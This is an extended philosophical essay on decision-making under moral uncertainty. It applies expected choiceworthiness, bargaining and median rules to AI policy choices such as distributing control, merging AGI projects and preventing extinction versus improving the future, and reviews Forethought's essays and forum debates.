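Hedden's result depends on a questionable exchange rate between total and average happiness. Greaves and Ord show that a similar result holds at any fixed exchange rate, if the population is large enough. They compare the Total View, total utilitarianism's measure of value, with the Average View, person-affecting views, and views on which each extra person adds less value than the last.

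Suppose a choice would slightly benefit people alive today but create some risk of extinction. As the possible future population grows, the loss according to the Total View grows without limit, while the benefit according to any rival view that favours the choice stays below some fixed amount. So with any credence above zero in the Total View, maximizing expected choiceworthiness means rejecting the choice once the possible population is large enough.

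The same happens for a different reason when the question is whether to add one person whose life is worth living but below average. On the Total View, the gain is the same however many people already exist. On the Average View, the loss shrinks towards zero as the population grows, because one more person hardly affects the average. Some philosophers designed intermediate views to agree with the Total View about small populations and with the Average View about large ones. Someone who divides her credence between the Total and Average Views does roughly the opposite, following the Average View when the population is small and the Total View when it is large.

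Greaves and Ord also estimate whether real populations are large enough. They suppose that humanity can expect another million years, with seven billion new people per century, and that everyone alive today could give up 0.1% of their lifetime wellbeing to reduce the risk of imminent extinction by one in 100,000. If a given benefit to a living person counts equally on both views, the sacrifice's advantage on the Total View is 99 times its disadvantage on a person-affecting view. The sacrifice then maximizes expected choiceworthiness for anyone whose credence in the Total View is more than about 1% of their credence in person-affecting views. For settling 100,000 planets, Greaves and Ord estimate the ratio at a hundred million.

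As the future gets larger, a rival view can avoid being outweighed only if the disvalue it assigns to that future also grows without limit. A view concerned only with suffering might meet this condition, since a larger future could contain more suffering. Critical-level views are another exception. On these views, an extra life improves the world only if its wellbeing is above some threshold. Credences in several such views combine into a single threshold, and if future lives fell below it, a larger future would count as worse.

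Greaves and Ord think a rule that lets any credence, however small, override everything else probably needs some correction. But they compare their extinction case to insuring a house, because an honest inquirer should probably have at least 1% credence in the Total View and few people find its advice in that case repugnant. They also say that rejecting expected choiceworthiness because of such results "does not seem unreasonable", though anyone who does so still has to find an alternative. The insurance comparison fits the original example policy of improving institutions and AI values, which is harmless on the other views, much better than it fits the version that doubles the risk of extinction.

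### Ceilings on value

A ceiling on value can prevent swamping. Suppose ordinary survival is worth the same on all three views, and on the potential view no future can be more than ten times as good. Then *k* can't exceed 10, and it takes at least 1.7% credence in the potential view to change the choice between distributing and improving. If value on the potential view is instead a simple head count, which has no ceiling, a credence of one in 70 trillion is enough.

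The ceiling has to apply to every view in which the decision-maker has any credence. Baker (2024), in *Expected Choiceworthiness and Fanaticism*, objects that total utilitarianism has no ceiling, since each additional happy person adds as much value as the last. If the decision-maker assigns a thousandth of her 12% credence in the potential view to the head-count version, that version alone gives improving institutions and AI values a lead of nearly ten billion points.

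She could instead put the ceiling in the decision rule, by converting choiceworthiness into a number that levels off at 100 before averaging. In Baker's example, an option is worth 5 points on a moderate view and a million on an extreme view that has a credence of one in 100,000. Its expected choiceworthiness is about 15, which beats a rival option worth 10. After the conversion, it scores only about 5, so the rival ranks higher.

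But the conversion also hides real differences between large stakes. In another of Baker's cases, one option is worth 100,000 points on a view with 49% credence, and the other is worth 10,000 on a view with 51%. Both numbers become 100, so the second option wins, although the stakes on the first view are ten times as high. Baker also considers someone who is unsure whether a ceiling is appropriate. If she weighs the capped and uncapped rules by the size of the stakes under each, the uncapped rule is likely to dominate.

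### Doug's Lie

MacAskill and colleagues illustrate the problem of infinite stakes with Doug, who can save ten lives by telling a lie that mildly harms someone. He has 99% credence in utilitarianism, on which lying is 9.99 points better than not lying, and 1% in an absolutist view on which lying is wrong whatever the consequences. If the absolutist view makes lying infinitely bad, the lie's expected choiceworthiness is minus infinity, so maximizing expected choiceworthiness requires Doug to let ten people die. The result would be the same if his credence in absolutism were one in a trillion.

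Jacob Ross, who first raised the problem, suggested either accepting this conclusion or denying that anyone should have more than an infinitesimal credence in such a view. MacAskill and colleagues reject both suggestions. On the usual understanding, if Doug has no credence in absolutism, no evidence could ever change his mind, even if all his most thoughtful peers came to accept it. Even an infinitesimal credence seems overconfident when some readings of Kant support the view. Accepting the conclusion gives Doug no guidance, because he should also have some credence in a view on which it is absolutely wrong *not* to save the ten. Each option then has some chance of being infinitely right and some of being infinitely wrong, so its expected choiceworthiness is undefined.

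Suppose the decision-maker in the illustrative example moves 1% of her credence, taken proportionally from her three views, to an absolutist version of the disempowerment view. On this version, the loss of human self-rule is infinitely bad, whether people die or live under permanent AI rule. Unlike Doug, who can avoid lying, she has no policy that avoids this risk. The probability of losing self-rule is 11% if she distributes control, 20% if she centralizes it and 15% otherwise, so every policy scores minus infinity. One repair is to compare these probabilities first and consider other matters only when they are equal. She should then distribute control, whatever the other 99% of her credence supports. She would also have to give up every chance of a near-best future to reduce the risk from 15% to 14.9999999%. Baker calls a similar repair "intuitively intolerable" because it makes all finite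 losses irrelevant.

MacAskill and colleagues' main reply is that factual uncertainty causes the same problem. For example, nobody should be certain that churchgoers don't enter an infinitely good heaven. They expect the best solution for factual uncertainty to work for moral uncertainty too. The decision-maker needs such a solution whatever she thinks of absolutism, because AI rulers might conceivably torment people forever. The reply shows that the problem isn't specific to averaging over moral views, but it doesn't settle which policy she should choose.

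Baker doubts that the solutions carry over so easily. One proposal for factual cases is to ignore possibilities that one knows to be false. That may deal with Pascal's Mugging, in which a stranger promises astronomical rewards in exchange for a wallet, since he is obviously lying. But nobody knows that every absolutist view is false in the way they know that the mugger is lying. Baker adds that a moral theory with enormous stakes can be as simple and explain as much as one with modest stakes, which is not true of the mugger's story. People have risked death rather than live under tyranny, so it would be rash to dismiss the absolutist view of self-rule as readily as the mugger's promise.

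Some philosophers doubt that fanaticism is a mistake. Suppose a prize a million times better always makes up for a 1% cut in the chance of winning. Each exchange looks attractive, but 2,000 of them turn a certainty into a chance of about two in a billion. *In defense of fanaticism* (Wilkinson, 2022) argues that people who reject fanaticism must refuse some attractive exchanges and let their rankings depend on remote events, including events in ancient Egypt. *Against Anti-Fanaticism* (Tarsney, 2023) argues that rejecting it in every case conflicts with three plausible principles: that preferences don't run in circles, that a minimal form of dominance reasoning is sound, and that any outcome could be better or worse. These arguments make fanaticism easier to accept when stakes are finite, but they don't help when every option has an undefined or infinite score.

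The second reply is that absolutism only ranks options, without specifying how much better one is than another. If so, the decision-maker can apply the Borda rule to all four views. Improving institutions and AI values still wins, and distributing control overtakes it only once credence in the absolutist view reaches about 17%. This reply suits a simple ban on lying better than absolutism about self-rule. Someone who finds the loss of self-rule infinitely bad will probably think that reducing its probability from 20% to 11% is a larger improvement than reducing it from 15% to 11%, and a ranking can't express that difference.

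The third reply concerns how Doug compares the two theories. The calculation treated saving a life as equally valuable on both, but lying could be equally bad on both instead. Saving lives would then have only infinitesimal value on the absolutist view, enough to break ties. MacAskill and colleagues suggest that Doug divide his credence in utilitarianism between these two comparisons. By their calculation, he should lie if his credence in utilitarianism under the second comparison is at least one ninety-ninth of his credence in absolutism.

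This works surprisingly well for self-rule. If losing self-rule is as bad on the absolutist view as on the disempowerment view, both views have the same gains and losses in the example: −5 for centralizing, +4 for distributing and 0 for improving. Suppose *k* is 10, so that improving would win without the absolutist view. With that view included, improving still wins if the decision-maker puts more than about 0.6% of her remaining credence in versions of her ordinary views whose stakes are on the same level as the absolutist view's.

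The drawback is that this small share of her credence now settles the decision, while the rest can only break ties. MacAskill and colleagues find the first comparison more plausible, so the deciding share is the one they consider less natural. They also concede, in response to Christian Tarsney, that treating some reasons as infinitely more important than others may not fit their account of a universal scale.

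### Infectious incomparability

A view can also disrupt the sum by leaving options unranked. Suppose someone thinks that all futures under human control are equally good, and that survival under permanent AI rule and extinction are both worse. She also thinks that neither of these two outcomes is worse than the other, that they are not equally bad, and that no reduction in the risk of one can make up for any increase in the risk of the other. MacAskill and colleagues call this radical incomparability, as opposed to mild incomparability, which still allows some trade-offs.

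One way to include such a view is to fill its gaps with numbers in every way consistent with the rankings it does give. One option is then better than another only if it has higher expected choiceworthiness however the gaps are filled. This works fairly well for mild incomparability, but radical incomparability leaves so much freedom in choosing the numbers that even a tiny credence in it can prevent almost any comparison. MacAskill and colleagues call this infectious incomparability. In their example, someone must choose between saving a hundred lives and curing another person's headache. She has 99.99% credence in utilitarianism and 0.01% in a view on which benefits to different people are incomparable. One can fill that view's gaps by valuing the cure at a trillion and the hundred lives at 1, so she can't conclude that saving the lives is better.

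In the illustrative example, 1% credence in the view about extinction and AI rule has the same effect. If extinction is more than about 5,600 points worse than human control and AI rule is hardly worse, centralizing scores higher than distributing. If AI rule is the terrible outcome instead, distributing scores higher. The four policies form six pairs, and she can rank only the pair of improving and doing nothing. She can put improving first because those two carry the same risks of extinction and AI rule.

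MacAskill and colleagues answer that a view so full of incomparability shouldn't share a unit with other views. Each completed version of it should instead be normalized by its variance, as for other incomparable views, which prevents it from having arbitrarily large stakes. If the decision-maker keeps her three original views on a common scale with equal units and normalizes them as a group, the new view can no longer block any of the six comparisons at 1% credence. It needs about 8% credence to block one.

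Tarsney objected that some of the views this method separates seem to share values. Suppose one theory holds that only pleasure matters, and another that pleasure and beauty both matter but can't be compared. The two appear to agree about pleasure. Similarly, the disempowerment view and the view on which extinction and AI rule can't be ranked seem to agree that both outcomes are catastrophes. MacAskill and colleagues are not wholly convinced by the objection, but suggest that one could instead normalize the two incomparable values within the theory.

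### Trimmed means and medians

Another approach, from Szabo and colleagues, is to replace the average, because a few extreme numbers can distort it. Their trimmed mean sorts the views by the value they give an option, removes views from each end until removing another would exceed a chosen share of credence, and averages the rest. Their highest median trims as far as possible, leaving each option with its middle value. At most half the credence is on views that give the option a higher value, and at most half is on views that give it a lower one.

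Szabo and colleagues describe a firefighting robot with 99% credence in utilitarianism, which values entering the left room at −1 and the right room at −2. A duty-based theory with 1% credence values them at −10,000 and −1,000. The credence-weighted averages are −100.99 and −11.98, so the robot goes right. A trimmed mean that removes up to 10% of the credence at each end excludes the duty-based theory, and the robot goes left. They prove that trimming prevents domination by any group of views whose combined credence is no more than the share trimmed from each end, but not by larger groups. Choosing the option with the highest median value protects against any group with less than half the credence.

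The following scores are measured relative to no action in the illustrative example, with *k* = 10. The trimmed mean removes up to 15% at each end.

| Rule | Centralize | Distribute | Improve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected choiceworthiness | −6.4 | +3.66 | +10.8 |
| Trimmed mean | −0.45 | +1.16 | 0 |
| Highest median | +3 | −1 | 0 |

Each rule recommends a different policy. The trimmed mean drops the potential view for every policy, so improving institutions and AI values ties with doing nothing, even though it is much better on one view and no worse on the others. If the trimming share is 10%, the potential view, which has 12% credence, keeps all its influence, and improving institutions and AI values ranks first again. So the decision depends on a cut-off that nobody has a principled way to choose.

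Choosing the option with the highest median here means choosing the one that is best on the extinction view. If any view has more than half the credence, the median depends only on that view, whatever the stakes on the others, which Szabo and colleagues concede may seem a serious drawback. The median also depends on where each view's scale starts. If the decision-maker takes the median of the gains over no action instead of the full values, distributing control has the highest median, at 1.5 points. So, like caution about moral risk, the median requires comparing levels of value across views.

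### Bargaining between views

A parliament limits domination by giving each view delegates in proportion to its credence and having them negotiate before choosing. *A Bargaining-Theoretic Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (Hilary Greaves and Owen Cotton-Barratt, 2024) credits the idea to Nick Bostrom and others, and Toby Newberry and Toby Ord developed it in a 2021 report. In a parliament of a hundred, the potential view has 12 delegates whether its stakes are ordinary or astronomical. Those delegates can still gain influence on the questions they care most about by giving way on others. But the result depends on how the delegates bargain and vote, which the analogy alone doesn't specify.

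Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, an earlier draft of the article, make it precise with a formula based on the mathematician John Nash's theory of bargaining. They choose the option *a* that maximizes

Π (CWᵢ(*a*) − CWᵢ(*d*))^C(*i*),

where *d* is the disagreement point, the result if the views fail to agree. For each view, one takes the gain over that point and raises it to the power of the credence in the view, then multiplies the results together. Multiplying all of a view's numbers by ten leaves the ranking unchanged, so *k* drops out and no view can dominate just by claiming higher stakes.

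The options include lotteries between policies. If doing nothing is the disagreement point in the illustrative example, none of the three original policies improves on it under all three views. The formula gives a lottery with about a 30% chance of centralizing, 55% of distributing control and 15% of improving institutions and AI values. This lottery is better than doing nothing under all three views, but only by 0.35, 0.70 and 1.08 points. If the shared merger from the previous section is available, which gains at least 2.5 points under every view, the formula selects the merger alone.

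Few governments would leave such a decision to chance. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt find a similar fault when the formula is applied to charity. Many donors who are unsure whether to help people or animals want to divide their money. The formula can recommend this, but it ranks a suitably weighted coin toss that gives everything to one cause just as highly.

The outcome also depends on what would happen without a deal. The analogy with bargaining doesn't settle this, because moral views don't literally negotiate. A view with little credence can still win if failing to agree would be very bad by its rival's standards but only slightly bad by its own, so the method reduces the risk of fanaticism without eliminating it.

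Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant (2025), in *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining*, propose a specific disagreement point, the allocation that applies if the views reach no deal. The decision-maker divides their resources among the views in proportion to their credence in each, and spends each share as that view recommends. They depart from this division only for a deal that is better according to every view. In one of the paper's cases, a donor is unsure between a view that favours more births and one that favours fewer. Separate donations to fertility and contraception programmes would cancel out, so the donor instead pays for malaria nets, which are worthwhile on both views.

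A foundation with the illustrative credences would start by spending half its budget on centralizing control, 38% on distributing it and 12% on improving institutions and AI values. If the effects are proportional to spending, this split is 1.12 points better than doing nothing on the extinction view, but 0.98 points worse on the disempowerment view and 0.58 points worse on the potential view. Spending the whole budget on the shared merger is better than this split on all three views, so advocates of each view would agree to it.

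The result of a bargaining method also depends on whether one takes decisions separately or together. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt imagine Jenny, who must decide whether to kill one person or let two die, and whether to give a million dollars to homeless people or to reducing extinction risk. She divides her credence equally between total utilitarianism, on which the donation matters far more than the killing, and common-sense morality, on which the killing matters far more. If she takes the questions separately, the formula has her toss a coin for each. If she takes them together, she lets the two die and gives the money to reducing extinction risk, because each view can prevail on the question that matters more under it. A government could likewise get different advice about a merger of AGI projects depending on whether it decided its research budget at the same time.

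Nobody can consider every decision at once, and any smaller grouping of decisions seems arbitrary. Partly for this reason, Greaves and Cotton-Barratt tentatively conclude that bargaining is inferior to at least one version of maximizing expected choiceworthiness. They think the most plausible reason to prefer bargaining is that it is less prone to fanaticism.

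## What the method says about real disputes over AI priorities

The closest published application of these ideas is Forethought's *Better Futures* (2025), a series of essays on whether people who care about the long-term future should try to make a good future better or only make sure there is one. In its basic model, the expected value of the future is roughly S × F. Surviving (S) is the probability that humanity gets through this century without a catastrophe that leaves the future almost worthless. Flourishing (F) is the expected value of the future if humanity survives in this sense, as a fraction of the value of the best feasible future.

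Suppose S is 80% and F is 10%, so that the future is worth 8% of the best feasible one. Raising S to 100% would make it worth 10%, a gain of 2 points. Raising F to 100% instead would make it worth 80%, a gain of 72 points, which is 36 times as much. In general, the ratio is

S(1 − F) / F(1 − S).

The ratio is 361 if S is 95% and F is 5%, 9,801 if S is 99% and F is 1%, and only 1.9 if S is 65% and F is 50%. Forethought guesses that it is on the order of 100.

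These ratios compare complete solutions to the two problems, or equal proportional progress on them. The ratios are smaller for equal gains in percentage points. Adding one percentage point to F is worth S/F times as much as adding one to S, which is 8 times as much with the first set of inputs and 99 times, instead of 9,801, with the most extreme.

Forethought adds that people who prevent a catastrophe have probably done so in a world that was going badly anyway. Suppose the world is equally likely to be well run, with F at 19% and a 2% risk of catastrophe, or badly run, with F at 1% and a 38% risk. On average, F is 10%. But if someone averts a catastrophe that would otherwise have happened, there is a 95% chance that the world is badly run, and the expected value of F falls to 1.9%. Preventing the catastrophe is then worth about a fifth of what the 10% average implied. Forethought concedes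 that the correlation could also be reversed. If a given amount of computing power can yield far more capability than people now expect, AI takeover is more likely, but the future it would destroy is also richer.

In the model, extinction and disempowerment by AI both lower S, because both have a value near zero, while a permanent human dictatorship mostly lowers F. The model also includes only one moral view, the potential view, so the ratio of 36 applies only within that view. On the extinction and disempowerment views, any future in which people survive and stay in control is as good as the best possible future, so there is no flourishing left to gain. For the no-action option in the illustrative example, the same calculation on the potential view alone gives an S of 85%, an F of about 31% and a ratio of 12.5.

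### Moral uncertainty in "No Easy Eutopia"

*No Easy Eutopia*, an essay by MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, defends a low value of F and then considers what someone unsure about ethics should make of it. They call a moral view fussy if it counts few futures as close to the best, and easygoing if it counts many. Total utilitarianism is fussy, because by its standard an ideal society that filled only the Milky Way would reach one 20-billionth of the best feasible value.

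A low ceiling on value doesn't necessarily make a view easygoing. If good and bad things each have their own limit, a civilisation spanning 10²² stars could lose half of all achievable value through one star system's worth of bad things. Views that subtract the bad from the good before applying a low ceiling are easygoing, but they allow a tiny change in the balance to move a future from no better than extinction to nearly perfect. MacAskill and Moorhouse find such views implausible.

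They illustrate the problem of choosing between views with three forms of utilitarianism, each with a credence of one third.

| View | Worst feasible future | Extinction | Common-sense utopia | Best feasible future |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value has no bounds | −1 | 0 | 0.0001 | 1 |
| Value has an upper bound only | −10,000 | 0 | 0.8 | 1 |
| Value has an upper and a lower bound | −1 | 0 | 0.8 | 1 |

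On this scale, the common-sense utopia is worth about 0.53 on average, so it is as good as a 53% chance of the best feasible future with extinction otherwise. MacAskill and Moorhouse call the scale arbitrary and also object to how it handles new evidence about the size of the universe. Around the 1920s, astronomers began to realise that the part of the universe people could affect is over a billion times larger than they had thought. If the gap between extinction and the best feasible future must be the same size on every view, that discovery should have cut the unbounded view's weight in decisions about outcomes of a fixed size to less than a billionth of what it had been. It would be absurd for a view on which scale matters to become irrelevant because the universe is larger than people had thought.

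They prefer two other methods. One is variance normalization over a fixed prior distribution of outcomes, which resembles the broad version of variance voting. The other compares views in pairs. The view bounded only above treats bad things as the unbounded view does, so a given amount of suffering can count the same on both. It treats good things as the other bounded view does, so the gap between extinction and the best future can be the same size on both. Together, these comparisons put all three views on one scale, on which the unbounded view has the most at stake.

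The test case is a choice between a safe option and an ambitious one. The safe option has a 90% chance of leading to the common-sense utopia, a 5% chance of a near-best future and a 5% chance of extinction. The ambitious option has a 70% chance of leading to a near-best future, a 20% chance of extinction and a 10% chance of a dystopia. On the first scale, the ambitious option is far worse than extinction because the worst future has a value of −10,000 on one view. With variance normalization, the safe option is slightly ahead. With pairwise comparison, the ambitious option is far ahead.

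MacAskill and Moorhouse draw only tentative conclusions. Under both methods they prefer, the gap between extinction and the best future is larger on the unbounded view than on the bounded ones. The fussy view should therefore have the most influence among options that are all better than extinction. The highest-ranked option can also depend on the choice of method.

For the decision-maker in the illustrative example, this is an argument that *k* is greater than 1, at least if she holds the potential view because she is a total utilitarian. It need only reach 1.25 before she should switch from distributing control to improving institutions and AI values. But all three views in the essay are utilitarian, and none values self-government for its own sake, so the essay offers little help in comparing the potential view with the disempowerment view. It also mentions an opposing reply, that someone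 who did not yet know what the universe was like might give the unbounded view most of its influence in universes where far more value is possible than in ours, and very little here.

### The tractability objection

None of this shows that anyone can raise F. Forethought says that if its case fails, it probably fails on tractability, meaning how much progress extra work would produce. Most people want to live, so a government that recognizes a threat to survival may act on it. But few people now care how their distant descendants use other star systems, and some improvements, such as rights for AI systems, may go against the interests of people alive today.

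A single country or foundation can also pursue more technical ways to improve the odds of survival, such as stockpiling protective equipment or funding alignment research, but rules for space or digital minds usually need legislation and often treaties. Some of the questions these rules would address will arise only after AI is very capable, when today's work on them may be irrelevant. A new field also takes years to develop, so this work looks better if AGI is at least three years away.

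Forethought's main reply is that problems differ less in tractability than in size or neglect. If each doubling of resources produces the same amount of progress, a problem ten times harder than a typical one would need about a thousand times the resources for 10% progress, and few problems are that hard. Forethought estimates that flourishing is 10 to 100 times more neglected than survival. MacAskill gives more weight to history. In *Existential Choices Symposium with Will MacAskill and other special guests*, which Tremlett (2025) hosted, he recalled that he had once been very sceptical about the tractability of work on AI takeover, and that years of research and new organisations had proved him wrong. This is encouraging, but people tend to remember the fields that succeeded.

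In *The Case For Trying To Make Good Futures Better*, the blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2026), who works for Forethought, estimates how tractable improving the future would have to be to match preventing extinction. He assumes a 10% chance of extinction and a 10% chance of a near-best future if humanity survives, and values every other surviving future 1% as much as a near-best one. Survival is then worth 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.109, and eliminating the risk of extinction gains about 0.011. Raising the chance of a near-best future by about 1.2 percentage points would gain as much. (The post gives 1.9, apparently because of an arithmetic error.) Bentham's Bulldog thinks a concerted research effort might raise the chance by a few points. If so, it would do more good than ending all risk of extinction, but his only evidence for that guess is how little work people have done so far.

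The other main objection is that the effects of such work will fade. In Tremlett's symposium, the philosopher Andreas Mogensen pointed out that extinction is permanent, while values and institutions change unless something locks them in. MacAskill replied that AGI or space settlement could lock them in, a point he and Assadi later made in their paper on Maxipok. MacAskill thought a lock-in quite a bit more likely this century than extinction, but Mogensen's gut reaction was that extinction is at least as likely.

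Ben Millwood points out in a comment on a later post that the objection partly applies to survival too. Preventing extinction now has a lasting effect only if the risk later falls and stays low. The usual reason to expect this is that humanity will spread through space, beyond the reach of any single disaster. But settlement on that scale would give ideas and social structures the same chance of lasting forever. Someone could still hold that survival is easier to lock in than values, but they would need to explain why.

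### The debate of 2025 and 2026

Forethought published the series after a public argument had begun. In March 2025 the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people who try to do good as effectively as possible, held a debate week on whether an extra person or dollar should go to preventing "our" extinction or to improving the futures in which "we" survive. Tremlett (2025), in *Discussion Thread*, collected the voters' reasons, many of which were about tractability. One commenter, Buck, thought that improving those futures was probably more important but much less tractable.

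Others appealed to moral uncertainty but reached opposite conclusions. Tremlett favoured preventing extinction because most moral frameworks recommend it, whereas visions of the future that seemed unobjectionable a century ago would probably look bad now. Another voter, zdgroff, replied in effect that survival is good only if the future is good, which is likely but not certain, while improving the future is good either way. Under expected choiceworthiness, the number of frameworks that recommend something doesn't matter in itself, because a large gain on one can outweigh small gains on many. But Tremlett's argument does imply that someone who promotes one vision of the best future should count a loss on every view that has a different one. The illustrative example assigns no such loss to improving institutions and AI values, which favours that option. Ozzie Gooen raised a similar concern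 in the thread, that capturing 5% more of the universe for utilitarian aims would mean 5% less for everyone else.

The votes are hard to interpret because the organisers defined "we" as Earth-originating intelligent life. As MacAskill explained in *Existential Choices Debate Week* (2025), an AI that killed everyone and built its own civilisation would not count as our extinction under this definition, so most AI safety work fell under improving the future. He expected few people who understood the question to vote for preventing extinction. One voter, William Kiely, said he had ignored the definition. Another contributor doubted that the question was worth asking, since few projects predictably affect only one of the two goals.

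A year later, Hutchinson (2026), in *Why are longtermists so much less focused on human extinction these days?*, wrote that more people who give great weight to the far future had come to worry about extreme concentration of human power. She attributed this partly to alignment looking more promising than it had ten years earlier. She also thought that AI had advanced too quickly for governments to keep up, but slowly enough for a few people to plan to control it, and that American institutions were in a worse state than one might have expected. She was unsure how far these reasons justified the shift, and suspected that she was partly following the fashion.

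In reply, MacAskill reported a survey he ran at a summit in February 2026, which asked where respondents would send a highly capable person. By a Borda count, they ranked AI-enabled concentration of human power first, misaligned power-seeking AI second and biological risks fifth. Only 16 people answered, and he warned that they were probably not representative. He also estimated that AI safety still gets 10 to 100 times as much money and labour as work on concentrated power. So people who think misaligned AI and concentrated power are equally serious risks might still want the next person to work on concentrated power.

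### A single state-backed project

Merging AGI projects is a harder test because people disagree about whether it would help at all. Suppose a government combined the leading Western projects into one that it backed and supervised. Forethought said in an earlier note on a single Western project that this would probably reduce racing and make a coup easier. Later arguments cast doubt on both the size and the direction of these effects.

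The case for a merger is strongest if competition is what makes AI dangerous. In *Community Polls on Alignment Controversies*, Brazilek, Tidmarsh and Woodward (2026) asked forum readers whether a world of many competing powers would lose more than 90% of the value it could otherwise keep. Paolo Bova answered that in most models of technology races, competition destroys most future value, at least in the worst cases. Competitors neglect safety even when they bear much of the risk, and they may go to war if they feel threatened. Another reader, Dawn Drescher, thought competition would also make extreme suffering far more likely. Gooen was less worried, because reasonable rivals could have capable AI systems negotiate for them. Bova also noted that concentrated power, too, can make most of the loss permanent.

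Concentration may even raise the risk of extinction. In a comment on Hutchinson's post, Bella suggested that a ruler who relied on AI to stay in power might give it more control, so that an AI takeover would come sooner and be more likely to succeed. If this effect outweighed the benefit of less racing, all three views would probably oppose the merger, and the decision would not require a method for handling moral uncertainty.

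People also disagree about how bad a permanent dictatorship would be. Forethought reports that a surprising number of early readers thought even a global dictator would have a good chance of creating a mostly great future, by working out what is valuable and coming to want it. MacAskill and Moorhouse disagree because they think people now agree about health and wealth largely because these are useful for almost any goal, and that this agreement will break down once technology lets everyone pursue their final goals. If reflection changes people's views partly at random, two people who start with similar views will tend to diverge as they reflect. That would make a single ruler unlikely to reach the right values, though it also gives little reason to expect many rulers to agree.

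In the Surviving and Flourishing model, a merger that works as its supporters hope raises S, but the risk of dictatorship lowers F. The merger is worth doing only if S × F rises. If S is 80% and F is 10%, a merger that removed every threat to survival would still do harm if it pushed F below 8%. If S is already 95%, losing one twentieth of F would cancel the largest possible gain in S, and at 99%, losing one hundredth would. So people who are more optimistic about survival should be harder to convince that a merger is worthwhile.

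More views can enter the sum through the illustrative example. Suppose the merger lowers the probability of extinction by *x* percentage points, raises that of survival without control by *y* and lowers that of a near-best future by *z*, while ordinary survival makes up the difference. With the usual credences and a point worth the same on every view, its gain over no action is

0.892*x* − 0.392*y* − 0.108*z*.

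Each point of extinction risk removed makes up for about 2.3 points of added risk to human control. Centralizing has an *x* of 3, a *y* of 8 and a *z* of 5, which gives the familiar −1.0. Several changes would reverse its place relative to doing nothing:

- a reduction in extinction risk of more than about 4.1 points instead of 3
- an increase in the risk of losing control of less than about 5.4 points instead of 8
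- a credence in the extinction view above 62.5% instead of 50%

Optimism about dictators is not enough to make the merger better than doing nothing when all three views are added together. Suppose the extra 8 points are all human dictatorships, each with probability *q* of creating a near-best future. On the potential view, the merger is better than doing nothing if *q* is above 62.5%. But in the sum over all three views, it still scores −0.04 when *q* is 1, because on the disempowerment view the loss of self-government counts in full, however wise the dictator. The result changes only if a point on the potential view is worth much more. With *k* at 10, the merger is better than doing nothing when *q* is above two thirds.

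The two sides could therefore agree about ethics and still disagree about the merger, or the reverse. Bova and Bella disagree mainly about the sign and size of *x*, which research on races and AI control could inform. Forethought's optimistic readers estimate *q* differently, and *q* depends partly on what counts as a near-best future.

### What the probability estimates count

Anyone who wants to replace the invented probabilities with published ones has to check what each estimate counts as a catastrophe.

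| Estimate | What it counts | Figure |
|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, a forecasting platform | Human extinction this century | About 4% |
| Superforecasters, people with strong forecasting records, in 2022 | Human extinction this century | 1% |
| Ord in 2020 | Any existential catastrophe this century | 16% |
| AI researchers surveyed by AI Impacts in 2023 | Extinction or similarly severe and permanent disempowerment, caused by AI | Median of 5% |
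| MacAskill in 2026 | An event by 2100 that stops Earth-originating life from ever spreading to the stars | Below 1% |

The first two rows cover extinction alone. Ord's and the researchers' figures combine extinction with other outcomes, so subtracting one row from another doesn't give the risk of disempowerment. The respondents, dates and causes also differ.

*25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) presents the newest public poll, which also asked only about extinction. Of 3,008 registered American voters polled between May 29 and June 3, 2026, 27% said that humanity was likely to go extinct because of AI, though only 6% named AI as one of their top two issues. The 27% is a share of voters, not a probability of extinction, and it doesn't show how many fear a future in which people survive without control.

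Even "extinction" means different things to different people. In Tremlett's symposium, Moorhouse put the extinction of Earth-originating intelligent life this century at much less than 1%, while Greg Colbourn, who campaigns for a pause in AI development, put it at about 90% without a global moratorium. They disagree about how dangerous AI is, but also about what counts as extinction. Moorhouse counted surviving AI systems as intelligent life, while Colbourn thought they would probably be neither alive nor morally important. Tremlett considered changing the definition so that a world with only non-conscious AI would count as extinct. Cotton-Barratt objected in the discussion thread that this would put a moral judgement into the question, and that people might then disagree forever about whether extinction had happened. An estimate that depends on such a judgement is a poor input to expected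 choiceworthiness, which requires the probability of an outcome that all the views can recognise.

A merged figure hides how much of the risk matters on the extinction view. Take Forethought's inputs, with S at 80% and F at 10% on the potential view, and suppose that people stay in control in every future that counts as surviving. With the illustrative credences and equal units, full success on flourishing is worth 0.12 × 72 = 8.64 points. Full success on survival is worth 0.12 × 2 + 0.38 × 20 = 7.84 points on the potential and disempowerment views together. It also gains up to 10 points on the extinction view, depending on how much of the 20% risk is extinction. If none of it is, flourishing is the better cause. If all of it is, survival is worth 17.84 points, more than twice as much as flourishing. The two are equal when extinction makes up 8% of the risk. (With *k* at 10, flourishing wins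 in every case.)

Estimates of that share are rare and uncertain. In his replies to Hutchinson, MacAskill put the chance that the human species survives past 2100 after losing control at more than 50%, and perhaps 80% or more. Keeping some people alive would take very few of an advanced AI civilisation's resources, so a few AI systems caring slightly about it would be enough. Another commenter, Linch, thought a takeover would probably kill either under 5% of people or over 95%. If a fifth of the total risk were extinction, survival would score 9.84 points and flourishing 8.64, but if a twentieth were, flourishing would be narrowly ahead.

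Merged estimates are least useful for policies that reduce one risk and increase the other. In the illustrative example, centralization cuts the risk of extinction from 5% to 2% but raises the combined risk of extinction and lost control from 15% to 20%. An official who tracked only the combined figure would reject centralization, and one who tracked only extinction would approve it, so choosing which figure to track also means choosing a moral view.
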